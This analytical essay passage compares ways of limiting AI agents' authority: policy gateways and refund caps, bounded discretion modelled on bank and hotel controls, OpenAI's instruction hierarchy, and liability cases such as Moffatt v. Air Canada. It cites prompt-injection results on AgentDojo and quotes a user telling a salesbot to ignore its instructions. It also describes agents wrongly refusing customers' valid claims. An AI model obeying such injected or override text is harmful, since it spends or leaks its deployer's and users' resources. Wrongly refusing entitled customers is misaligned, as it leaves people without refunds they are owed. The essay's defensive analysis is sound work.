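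Companies can already buy this kind of control. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every call unless a written policy permits it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule meant to let one user, John, process refunds of "$500 or less". The policy code permits only amounts below $500, so John's agent could not refund exactly $500. The error is trivial, but AWS made it in a teaching example with only two conditions.

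Deciding where to put the checkpoint is harder. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, such as a spending threshold inside the payment system. *Authorization Architectures* notes that a check near the model has access to the conversation and the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the payment system is hard to bypass but often receives only a payment request and a valid credential. On-behalf-of tokens can carry some of the missing context. The review recommends using several checks in layers.

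### What a complete check would have to know

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* tries to define everything that such a decision depends on. The context of an action includes the user's request, the steps the agent has already taken, its memory, the state of the systems around it, which parties have authenticated themselves, and who may access what. Let Hₐ equal 1 if the proposed action serves the user's objective and 0 if it doesn't. The action is secure when four conditions hold:

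1. **Task alignment:** the objective is one the agent may pursue, and its steps so far serve that objective.
2. **Action alignment:** Hₐ = 1.
3. **Source authorisation:** every source whose instructions led to the action has authenticated itself, or else Hₐ = 1.
4. **Data isolation:** information flows only to recipients who may receive it.

The "or else" in the third condition lets a user tell an agent to follow a recipe from an unauthenticated website. But the second condition already requires Hₐ = 1, so the third holds whenever the second does and excludes nothing further. In the paper's own example, a recipe page instructs a shopping agent to pay with a particular card. The paper counts this as a violation of source authorisation even though buying the ingredients serves the user's objective, but its formula accepts the page as a source because the purchase serves that objective.

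The decision therefore depends mostly on Hₐ, the question of whether an action serves the task. The paper calls Hₐ an oracle, meaning that it specifies what a checker would need to know but not how to compute it. Language models can approximate the answer but may not do so consistently, especially when someone is trying to mislead them. A deployer that asked a second model for Hₐ would also be leaving the decision to a model again. Supporters of fixed rules mostly avoid the question by writing narrower conditions that a program can check against records.

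### A refund agent with four rules

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds, which its customers cannot do for themselves. The shop's payment service applies four rules to every refund the agent proposes:

1. The order must belong to the signed-in customer.
2. A refund of up to £50 is automatic.
3. A larger refund needs a second check, by a person or a separate system.
4. Automatic refunds to one customer may total at most £150 in a calendar month. Anything beyond that also needs the second check.

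If customer c asks for an amount a on order o, and has already had T in automatic refunds that month, the service pays at once only if:

owner(o) = c, a ≤ 50 and T + a ≤ 150

A customer writes that her £32 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The model works out which order she means and proposes a refund of £32. The service takes her identity from the login session and the order's owner from the shop's records. The two match, £32 is under £50, and her total for the month rises from zero to £32. The service pays. The model is useful for understanding the complaint and finding the order, but it has no power to approve the refund.

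A man asks for a refund on his neighbour's order, saying that she is in hospital and has asked him to deal with it. The model may well believe him, but the service refuses because the signed-in customer does not own the order. If he instead claims that a manager has already approved a £200 refund on his own order, the service sends the request for a second check, as it would any other £200 refund, because none of its rules depend on such claims.

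The rules do much worse against a more ordinary lie. A customer falsely says that her £45 lamp arrived broken. The order is hers, the amount is under the limit, and she has had no other refunds that month, so the service pays, as the rules require. The test request in AWS's *policy integration* guide, a $750 refund with the reason "Defective product", raises the same problem. The gateway should deny it because of the amount, but the amount rule doesn't check whether the product was defective.

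Encouraged, she asks for four more refunds of £45, each on a different order. Each request satisfies the first two rules, so without a monthly cap the shop would pay her a total of £225 with no second check. With the cap, the first two of these requests go through, bringing her total to £135. The service holds the other two because either one would take the total to £180, which is over the cap.

To stop her, the service had to keep a record of what it had already paid. Several recent systems give the checking code this kind of memory. *LEANGUARD* (2026) treats each action as a change from one state to another, so a decision can depend on earlier actions and on whether the agent has already attempted the operation. *TraceGrant* (2026) tracks the budget remaining for each task as the agent's actions use it up.

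If the agent submits all five requests at once, and the service reads the monthly total before recording any of the payments, it finds a total of zero each time and all five succeed. To prevent this, the service has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that the guarantee in *Bounded Agents* about combinations of actions holds only if the system decides on requests one at a time. An agent may also pay twice if it retries a payment that went through but whose confirmation was lost.

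In OpenAI's terms, the maximum completed effect for one customer is £150 a month, however easily the model can be fooled. For the whole shop, it is £150 a month for each account a fraudster can open or steal, or £1.5 million a month for 10,000 accounts. A shop worried about this also needs a cap on the agent's total payments.

Caps are harder to apply to information than to money. *Authorization Architectures* sets out seven requirements for agent authorisation and finds that the least satisfied is a limit on what an agent can learn by combining sources that it may read individually. The payment service can add £45 to £90, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether a calendar entry and a location record together reveal too much.

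### Cases the rules leave out

None of the four refund rules compares the refund with the price, and a shop might not notice this gap until it lost money. A customer who paid £12 for a lamp could get £45 back if the model misread the order or accepted a wrong price from her. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the general problem in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their system guarantees that an agent obeys the written policy, but it cannot supply a condition that the policy's author meant to include and left out.

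Rules can also forbid too much. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate companies' written policies into rules that a simple program could enforce. The model mistranslated some instructions that a human clerk would have understood. One policy told staff to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. In a telephone company's policy, an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. When Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations against that rule, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in cases the agent had handled successfully.

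Supporters can reply that these faults were found before they affected any customer, and that nobody can inspect a language model's judgment as directly as a fixed rule. Yu and colleagues' software checks whether each rule can work, for example by testing whether it blocks the only tool that could satisfy it. On an airline's policy, it repaired or rejected 37% of the model's candidate rules because they failed such checks. Replaying past conversations then catches rules that work but forbid the wrong thing.

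Yu and colleagues tested the surviving rules on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written company policies. The rules reduced the share of an agent's changes to airline bookings that broke the measured policy clauses from 66.3% to 2.6%. In the retail tasks, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent ran on a fairly small open model, which probably made the need for rules look greater than it would with a leading one. Palumbo and colleagues ran the same benchmark with three stronger models from around the start of 2026, all of which had the policy in their instructions. Adding enforcement raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail ones. For one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, success on the airline tasks fell slightly.

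Blocking an agent's actions can help it finish its work, because the program returns a reason with each refusal and the agent can use it to correct itself. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives the example of a customer who is returning an order and asks for the refund on his Mastercard. The agent proposes this, but the stored record shows that he paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy requires a refund to the original payment method. The program sends the proposal back for revision, the agent explains the constraint, the customer agrees, and the second attempt succeeds.

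These results concern situations that a policy's writers had foreseen. For unforeseen situations, the usual proposal is to block by default and send anything unfamiliar for a second check. This is a strong answer when the alternative is paying a thief, but a weaker one when a customer's five lamps all arrived broken because they came from one bad batch. Her fourth and fifth refunds wait in the same queue as the fraudster's, and if many honest cases end up there, the shop has moved the work to human reviewers. Blocking by default also doesn't help with the £12 lamp, where the rules allow a payment that they should have stopped.

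### Facts that reach the rules through the model

A program that decides whether to pay still needs facts, and the model may be supplying them. *Authorization Architectures* warns that when a system has no trustworthy source for a fact, its decision may rest on information "produced by the very model it governs". If the refund service relied on the agent to report whether the item was faulty, a customer could talk the agent into saying yes, and the service would then pay the refund.

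One remedy is to accept facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages, as Yu and colleagues' program does. The program ignores an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer. Each approval also covers only one attempt, so an agent whose payment fails must ask again before retrying.

Although this protects the user from her agent, she can still deceive the shop. Some of Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules depend on the reason a passenger gives for cancelling, which the program extracts from the conversation. A passenger who knows which reasons qualify can give one even if it isn't true. Human staff face the same difficulty, and companies often deal with it by requiring a record instead of relying on the customer's word. The shop could pay for a broken lamp only after its warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. That would stop the woman whose lamp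 isn't broken from being paid, or at least make her send it back, but every honest customer would also have to post a broken lamp and wait.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes between information that can inform a decision and information that can authorise it. An agent may use the company directory to work out which of two people called Chen should receive a report, but not to authorise sending the report to somebody new. In the refund case, the agent can use the customer's story to find the right order to look up, while the session and the order record determine whether she may have the money. A mistake can still get through. If she bought two lamps and the model refunds the wrong one, the refund passes the ownership rule because both orders are hers.

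### Deciding what belongs to the task

OpenAI's invoice agent stayed within its payment limit and used an approved vendor, so a rule about amounts and vendors would have let the renewal through. A better rule would allow payment only for invoices that match an existing purchase order. The renewal has no purchase order, so the payment system would block it without having to identify it as a contract. Much of the skill in this approach is finding a fact that software can check in place of the judgment one wants.

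Such substitutes block some legitimate actions and allow some illegitimate ones. Yu and colleagues tested one on banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Their rule allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or had paid before. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero. But it also refused a legitimate request to pay a bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill, and success on ordinary tasks with no attack under way fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent someone in the user's payment history the payment that the attacker had asked for. The rule allowed this although the user had never requested the payment.

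The deployer could instead write new rules for each task. *Sapien* (2026) considers the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone. An exact rule cannot be written at the outset, because nobody knows the recipient or the amount until the agent has read the transaction history. Sapien therefore generates a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, and lets the policy refer to what the agent finds later.

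Writing rules for each request is more flexible, but it depends on how much the request specifies. Yu and colleagues reran Progent, an earlier system that uses a language model to write these rules. Attacks still succeeded 5.6% of the time, and twelve of the sixteen successes came from two tasks. Both tasks asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, so a policy derived from the request could not determine whom to pay. A more basic objection is that the decision still depends on a model's judgment, only earlier, when the model interprets the task and writes the rules.

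OpenAI's guide gives models a limited role that most supporters of this view could accept. It distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory checks, in which a second model looks for ambiguity and recommends referring the case to someone. An advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. A model used this way can make the system more cautious but can't give the agent more authority.

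Too much caution can also harm people, and better rules won't remove this problem. The program can only approve or reject what the agent proposes, so it can't help when the agent wrongly holds back. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses one version of the problem. In its design, a model decides when to unlock each tool that changes records, under instructions to apply the conditions stated in the policy and not to withhold a tool because of a condition it has inferred. But this relies on a model to follow instructions, and on this view models are unreliable.

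Suppose a customer writes that her toaster gives off smoke, and the agent wrongly tells her that the return period has ended. She gives up. Because the agent proposed no refund, the refund rules never run and the payment service has no record of her request. The shop can reduce this risk by offering, beside the chat, a refund form that applies the same four rules without the agent. That works for customers who know what they are owed and can find the right box to tick. The people who most need an agent often can't, so whether the rules are applied to their case still depends on the model's interpretation of it.

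## The view that an agent may use bounded discretion, as trained staff do

A good shop assistant who hears that a toaster is giving off smoke first tells the customer to unplug it. If the return period ended last week, she probably refunds the money anyway or finds someone who can. She does this without a specific rule about smoking toasters. Supporters of discretion think that an agent doing her job should have some of her freedom, within limits that the deployer sets and checks.

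### Judgment that rules cannot remove

The case for discretion starts from the claim that no set of rules settles every case, so somebody always exercises judgment, whether or not the organisation admits it. The shop that held up refunds on five broken lamps can now write a rule for bad batches, but that rule won't cover a flooded courier's van or a recall notice with the wrong model number. Until someone writes a rule for those cases, a person or a program has to decide what to do, even if the decision is to make the customer wait.

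The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), held that an official has discretion whenever the effective limits on his power leave him a choice of actions. By this definition, if a shop tells its agent never to refund more than £50 but gives it a credential that works up to £500, the agent has discretion up to £500, because the credential sets the effective limit. Davis criticised American police forces for pretending to enforce every law fully when their officers chose each day whom to arrest. An organisation that denies its staff have discretion does not reduce that discretion, but makes it more dangerous, because the organisation then has no reason to guide or review how staff use it.

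The political scientist Michael Lipsky, in *Street-level Bureaucracy* (1980), reached a similar conclusion about teachers, police officers and welfare workers. He argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the policy that the public experiences, and that their work is too complicated to reduce to a formula. He contrasted them with a drill sergeant, who can make recruits march in step without knowing anything about them. Front-line workers have to respond to each person as an individual, but they have so many people to deal with that they end up processing them in bulk. An agent might partly escape this problem, since it can give its thousandth customer of the day as much attention as its first. (Lipsky also thought discretion was good for workers' self-respect, which is no reason to give it to software.)

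In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. He also distinguished three meanings of the word. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has discretion in the sense that he needs judgment to apply the standard. If the order is to take any five men, he has discretion in the sense that the choice is his. People also say that an official has discretion when nobody can overrule him.

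For most agents, supporters of discretion need to defend only the judgment involved in applying a standard. An agent told to "waive the fee if our delay caused it" has to work out what caused the fee. Telling it to "waive any ten fees a day" would let it choose whom to favour, which is much harder to justify. Even if rules always leave some cases undecided, that doesn't mean the agent's decision should be final.

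Davis wanted to abolish unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, structuring it means guiding how officials choose within them, and checking it means having someone else review the choice. According to Reiss (1970), a sociologist who reviewed the book for the *Michigan Law Review*, Davis relied mainly on rules to confine discretion, openness to structure it, and supervision to check it. Davis sought "the optimum degree" of control for each power, rather than the maximum. Reiss complained that Davis never explained how to find this optimum and gave no evidence that such controls had made officials fairer. He also suspected that rules can create discretion as well as remove it, because a more detailed rulebook gives an official more to choose from.

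### How banks bound a teller's judgment

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, gives its examiners long checklists of the controls a bank should have. One of them, *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), has 93 steps and few explanations, but the purpose of each control is usually clear.

Tellers may keep only a limited amount of cash, which caps what a robbery, theft or bad mistake can cost. Each teller has sole access to one drawer, so a shortage points to one person. For the same reason, the FDIC wants banks to forbid "kitties", pools of cash that nobody can trace to an individual. A single missing $20 note is probably a slip, so the bank also keeps a running record of each teller's surpluses and shortages to spot repeated losses that probably aren't accidental.

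Above a set dollar amount, a teller needs an officer's approval to cash a cheque or pay a withdrawal. The approval is meant to catch expensive mistakes, such as believing a plausible customer with a forged cheque, before the money leaves the bank. Loans can also need advance approval, from a loan committee, because of their size or the borrower's total debt, according to the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2021). Counting total debt catches a borrower who splits one large loan into several small ones, much as the shop's monthly cap caught the woman with the lamps.

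Some steps require dual control, meaning that two people must act to complete them. The FDIC expects it for opening the vault, counting shipments of currency, and opening and counting the bags that businesses leave in the night depository. The depositor isn't there to watch, so a lone employee could pocket some of the cash and say the bag was short. Dual control also protects an honest employee, who has a witness if the customer miscounted.

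To test a bank's separation of duties, the FDIC's examiners check that different people originate, enter and review changes to a customer's record, and that a document authorises any change of name or address. Otherwise a clerk could redirect a customer's statements to a new address and then empty the account without the customer noticing. In the Instagram attacks, the attackers needed only a single chat. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described banks that lost money after failing to separate duties in the normal way (OCC, 2000). It has since replaced that guidance.

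Compulsory leave is another of these controls. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), last revised in October 2025, tells banks to keep people in jobs such as trading and wire transfer from doing their work, in person or by computer, for at least two consecutive weeks a year while someone else does it. This is because most frauds need the wrongdoer's continual presence. For example, a clerk who steals one customer's payment and covers the gap with the next customer's has to keep doing so, and the scheme fails when a colleague opens the post instead. The Federal Reserve adds that the absence must be long enough for pending transactions to clear and for someone independent to monitor them.

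A bank's transaction records show who did what, but they may not show why a teller accepted one customer's story and rejected another's. Davis wanted officials to give reasons to the people they turned down and let them reply. Having to write down a reason discourages people from making decisions they would not want to defend, and the written reason helps a reviewer tell an honest mistake from a favour to a friend.

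Finally, supervisors sample. The FDIC's checklist includes surprise counts of vault cash and a review of some of the occasions on which staff overrode a control. These are meant to find problems that the people involved have no interest in reporting. A fairly small sample can find a common problem. Suppose staff make a certain mistake in 1% of decisions, and a reviewer who would recognise it checks n decisions at random. Her chance of finding at least one example is:

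1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 decisions, this is about 95%. She would almost certainly miss a fraud that happens once in 100,000 decisions, which is one reason banks don't rely on samples alone. Determined insiders sometimes defeat the other controls too.

### A hotel's allowance and a shop's

Some employers give front-line staff money to spend on their own judgment. The best-known example is the hotel company Ritz-Carlton, whose co-founder Horst Schulze let every employee spend up to $2,000 to fix a guest's problem without asking a manager. He reasoned that a loyal guest is worth far more than that to the company over the years. Employees can choose any remedy within the spending limit, so a porter can deal with a ruined suit or a lost toy without waiting for a policy on it.

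The case is good evidence that a business can tolerate this much discretion, but a hotel has advantages that many deployers lack. It knows who its guests are, they are in the building, and it picked and trained the staff who hear their complaints. An online shop that announced the same allowance for its agent would receive many false claims about ruined suits.

A more cautious shop could still borrow the idea. Suppose it accepts returns for 30 days and wants its agent to deal with customers who miss the deadline. It might give the agent these instructions:

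1. **Purpose:** keep customers from losing money because of delays they could not reasonably avoid.
2. **Budget:** £60 per customer per year, and £1,000 a day for the whole shop.
3. **Criteria for exceptions:** the item is fit to sell again, it is at most 14 days late, and the agent would accept the same reason from any other customer.
4. **Duty to escalate:** refer the case to a member of staff if it exceeds the budget or if anyone but the shop could lose by a mistake.
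5. **Record:** note the facts relied on, where they came from, and why they justified an exception.

A woman wants to return a £38 coat nine days late. The courier's records show that the coat sat in a depot for the first eleven days of the return period. The agent can check this and accept the return. A man wants to return an identical coat, also nine days late, and says the delay was because his mother died. The agent can't easily check this, and demanding a death certificate over a £38 coat would be unkind. It takes his word and records that it did so, which will help the shop notice if he gives the same reason again.

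The payment service can enforce the budget in ordinary code, just as it enforces the refund rules. Supporters of discretion accept this, but they disagree with supporters of fixed rules about what should happen within the limits, where the agent can distinguish the grieving man from someone who merely forgot. The agent can also be stricter than the rules. When the woman with the £45 lamp asks for her third refund in a week, it can request a photograph before proposing a payment that the rules would allow.

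A budget is much less useful when a mistake would harm someone other than the deployer. Moving an account to a new email address costs the shop almost nothing, so a budget won't stop a thief who asks for it. The fourth instruction therefore sends such requests to a member of staff, however convincing the customer is. The case for discretion is strongest for favours that the deployer can pay for itself, and much weaker for decisions about a person's identity.

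### OpenAI's levels of authority

Companies that build language models also have to decide how much to leave to the model's judgment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
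2. **System:** OpenAI's rules for particular products or kinds of user, such as children.
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever builds a service on the model, which in a shop or bank is usually the deployer.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using the service.
5. **Guideline:** defaults, such as those on tone, that the context alone can override.

Text from web pages, documents and tools has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. OpenAI adopted this order of authority in September 2025. The latest update to the spec, in August 2026, was mostly about other subjects, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the order.

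Under the ranking, the model should follow the deployer when a deployer and a user disagree. That makes sense for powers the user lacks, since the deployer supplied them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model that it is a car salesbot, authorised to offer deals on the cars in a catalogue. If a user then tells it to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for $1, the model should refuse.

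OpenAI classifies this as a conflict with the developer's *implicit* instructions. The model has to infer what a dealer who authorised "deals" would accept. The dealer clearly wouldn't accept $1, but it is harder to know whether they would accept 15% off for a customer who mentions a rival's quote. The order of authority doesn't help, because the dealer outranks the customer but has said nothing about rival quotes.

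Much of the spec concerns judgments of this kind. The model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, consider whether the instruction is a mistake, keep side effects in proportion to the task, and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes some of this guidance as "decision rubrics", which list what to weigh in grey areas where no mechanical rule exists. OpenAI compares the spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case. But it also defends detailed written guidance, partly because a model rarely knows a user's full situation. A teller who has served the same customer for twenty years knows more about that customer's situation and so needs less guidance.

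OpenAI allows a model less initiative than Schulze allowed a porter. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In an example about a business trip to London, before booking anything, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit. It must then stay within the agreed scope, even if going further seems best for the user. OpenAI also forbids the model to pursue goals of its own, including enforcing laws or morality, so a customer's sad story alone wouldn't justify waiving a fee.

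These rules work better when an agent spends its user's money than when it spends the deployer's. The traveller can raise her own budget to $5,000 by agreeing to it, but a shop's customer can't raise the shop's refund budget that way. The order of authority should keep the agent within the shop's budget, provided that the shop has stated its limits or made them obvious. A deployer that says only "be generous" leaves the model to guess those limits. The spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet follow it fully, so a deployer can't rely on a sentence in the spec to enforce a limit.

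### Unequal treatment by people with discretion

Davis warned that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos tested how American officials use a very small power, the choice of whether to answer an email. They sent simple questions to more than 19,000 local offices, including school districts, libraries and sheriffs, under names that sounded either white or black (*Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, 2019). The response rate was 72% for white-sounding names and almost 4 percentage points lower for black-sounding names. Replies to black-sounding names were also less likely to be cordial.

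Nobody could have found this by reading one office's correspondence, because offices also ignored more than a quarter of the senders with white-sounding names, so a single unanswered email proves little. Reiss had similarly argued that in civil rights cases it is often easier to show that an employer discriminates against a group than to prove an injustice to one member of it. He added that detecting a failure to act may require studying people who never entered an agency's caseload.

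Inconsistent treatment of customers is a serious problem for the controls that banks use. A reviewer who samples an agent's fee waivers may find a sensible reason for every one and still miss that the agent asks some customers for proof and takes others at their word. The instruction to accept the same reason from any other customer is a good standard, but a reviewer can't tell from one case whether the agent met it. Someone has to compare many cases, including those in which the agent didn't waive the fee.

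Fixed rules avoid some of this because the payment service doesn't use the customer's name. But the model still decides which refunds to propose, so even a deployer that rejects discretion has to make the same comparison.

### One habit across millions of cases

Language models learn from what people write, so it would be surprising if they had none of people's prejudices. They also work on a much larger scale than people do. If an agent wrongly turned away an extra 4% of one group of customers, that would be 40,000 people in every million, which would have the effect of a policy that nobody had adopted.

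Lipsky's front-line workers also made policy through their habits, but their habits varied. A customer refused by one clerk can try another clerk or come back another day. When one model handles every request, the customer meets the same habits each time, and may meet them at other banks that use the model. Differences among human staff give people a second chance, though they are also unfair because the outcome depends on who is on duty.

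Supporters of discretion reply that a shared habit is easier to find and correct. A tester needs about 2,000 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between response rates of 72% and 68% at the usual 5% significance level. A tester can send an agent 4,000 requests, identical except for the names, in an afternoon. No bank could do this to a clerk, and a bank with a hundred clerks would have to do it a hundred times. The deployer can then correct the agent everywhere at once, whereas retraining a hundred clerks takes months and may not work.

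OpenAI's experience gives some support to this reply. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. A less obvious fault lasted longer. OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at the "Extended" setting on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 4 February. In both cases, one change fixed the problem for everyone. But neither fault involved unequal treatment, and monitoring that counts flagged content wouldn't detect that an agent had charged a fee it should have waived.

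The reply is convincing about correcting an agent's habits but less so about discovering them, because a habit may appear only with phrases that the tester didn't try. Fraudsters are also searching for these habits. A story that works on the agent once may work thousands of times, and a fraudster who finds one can share it, as the hackers did on Telegram. If fraudsters tried the same story on a hundred clerks, a clerk would probably soon get suspicious.

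Good records make it easier to correct a mistake that is discovered late. If a shop learns in June that its agent has been rejecting a valid reason for late returns since January, it can search the agent's records for that reason and repay everyone affected. It could hardly do this if a hundred clerks had refused the customers in person. But someone at the shop has to order the search and agree to pay. The Federal Reserve tells bank directors that they may delegate a bank's daily business to its staff, but not their own responsibility for the consequences of unsound policies.

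## The view that a named person should exercise the extra authority

On the fourth view, a person should be responsible for each use of extra authority from the start, not just check for mistakes months later. The agent can read the complaint, collect the records and recommend a remedy, but a named member of staff must take any step that the user couldn't take alone. If Instagram's recovery tool had worked this way, it could have gathered a locked-out owner's proof of identity, but only an employee could have linked the account to a new email address.

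### Sanctions as a reason for trust

Anthropic has published a "constitution" that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, and compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgment instead of following a checklist. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, written for the Integrity Institute, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that skill is only part of the reason people trust professionals. A doctor or lawyer needs a licence, and can be sued, dismissed or struck off for a bad decision. Claude has no licence to lose and can't pay damages, so in their view Anthropic has given it a professional's discretion without the accountability that would justify it.

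This argument depends partly on deterrence. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a legal paper on AI agents, gives the example of an estate agent whose client wants to hide a crack in a house from buyers. She refuses because she could lose her licence and the buyers could sue her. An AI agent has no such fears, and without safeguards it would write a false description of the house. But it would also refuse if its developer had made it follow a rule against helping with fraud. Fear of punishment is therefore one way to get careful conduct, and we need evidence to tell whether training works as well.

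The argument also relies on the need for someone to compensate the victim. This fits surgeons better than the people who usually hold extra authority. A bank teller has no professional licence, and a customer who loses money will normally pursue the bank, which can afford to pay. The bank could be just as liable for its software as for its tellers.

Wimmer and colleagues also worry that describing an AI system as using judgment lets a company blame the system for what the company built and deployed. They draw a parallel with autonomous weapons, where some people hold that a machine shouldn't decide to kill, however reliable it is. Few people would object to a reliable machine refunding a £32 kettle, but many might object to one cutting a disabled person's care.

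### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. Agency law determines when the agent's acts bind the principal, and it distinguishes two kinds of authority.

Actual authority is what the principal has told the agent to do, plus whatever the agent reasonably understands that to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although another courier charges $100 and the post office $75. The boss did not specifically authorise FedEx, but the assistant probably had implied authority to use it because the choice was reasonable in the circumstances.

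Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. If a shop puts a clerk behind its returns desk, customers can reasonably assume that the clerk may accept returns, even if the manager has privately said not to. When a deployer's AI agent serves a customer, the customer is the outsider, so this is the doctrine that would protect her.

Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts can apply apparent authority to chatbots without new law. Her main example comes from a social media post. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The chatbot had no actual authority to offer discounts, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The case is difficult because customers can usually rely on a price from a shop's official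 chat window, but someone who had to argue for an hour to get it has good reason to doubt it.

Other scholars think the doctrine fits badly. Desai and Riedl point out that software can't give the mutual consent with which legal agency begins, and doesn't fear the penalties used to discipline agents. They would use agency law to identify problems, then prevent them largely through engineering, such as interfaces that let a seller's system accept or reject an order. *Agents Aren’t Agents* adds that an AI agent follows rules from its trainer, host, developer and user all at once, so it can't give any of them the undivided loyalty expected of a legal agent. The paper concludes that the company providing the AI agent should be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what the software does.

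It also warns that companies can escape this responsibility by getting users to approve an agent's actions, which makes a harmful outcome look like the user's decision. A company could also have a junior employee approve the actions, so naming a person as the decision-maker doesn't show that they had real control over the decision.

### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week, and spent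 months exchanging emails with staff. An employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still didn't pay the difference.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given false information (negligent misrepresentation), so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can have apparent authority. The ruling also has limited weight. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* remarked that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably wouldn't be written in a small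 claims court.

Later rulings differ. In a case the Hangzhou Internet Court decided in January 2026, a chatbot had invented a university campus and promised the user ¥100,000 if it was wrong. According to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that the promise didn't bind the company behind the chatbot and that a provider isn't liable for errors unless it was at fault. Sixth Tone reported a further reason, that the developer had never authorised the system to make commitments for it. A shop that gives its agent a refund tool has given it some authority, so the shop would find that defence harder to use.

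In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes, and Google did not correct them after the publishers formally demanded that it stop, according to ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

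Some companies honour a chatbot's mistaken offer without a legal ruling against them. A chatbot at BMW Toronto offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his used car, and the dealership honoured the offer after CBC News contacted it. The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay 5000 extra for used X3* (2026) reported the sales manager's explanation that the chatbot had confused what the customer owed on the car with what the dealership would pay for it. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reported that the dealership now leaves such transactions to people. However, the manager traced the chatbot's mistake to a miscommunication by a human employee.

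In the Canadian and German cases, the court or tribunal held a company responsible for a statement that no individual had approved. Customers therefore don't need a named approver to have someone to sue. The case for having one has to be that she prevents mistakes, or that some decisions are invalid without her.

### A tax official who did not read his letter

The second reason is strongest in government. When a statute gives an official discretion, common-law courts generally require the official to consider the particular case instead of applying a fixed policy automatically or letting someone else dictate the answer. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia decision, shows what can happen when a computer produces the answer and the official doesn't look at it.

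Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, entered some information into a template system, which generated and sent a letter. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, if paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich paid that amount on the last day. The office later decided to waive only a very small part of the interest. Celantano testified that he hadn't read the letter before it went out and didn't know how the sentence about interest had got into it.

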